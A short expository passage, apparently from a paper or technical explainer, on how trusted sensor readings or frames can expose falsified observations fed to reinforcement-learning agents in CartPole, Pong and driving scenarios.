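Venkatesh and colleagues show how much this can help in CartPole. When the attacker could falsify the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, the range of possible positions shrank from 0.10 to about 0.009. The speeds determine how far the cart and pole move at each step, so each observation also constrains the earlier and later ones.

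The sensor has to measure something that the attacker needs to falsify. If SHIFT-I shows a driver that the car has already passed a crossing, a trusted odometer would contradict the image. It wouldn't reveal a pedestrian that SHIFT-O had removed from the image, but a separate distance sensor might. In Pong, a trusted score would show that the agent was losing the real game while seeing an imaginary one, but only after it had conceded a point.

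If a single trusted frame arrives before the harm is done, it can expose the false sequence and give the agent a correct starting point. In Pong, the agent would need two in a row to know the ball's direction. An agent with an exact model of a deterministic game could then work out later states from its own actions. If the game has chance events, or the agent has only a learned model, its belief set would start to grow again at the next step, and it would need another trusted frame before the set grew too large.
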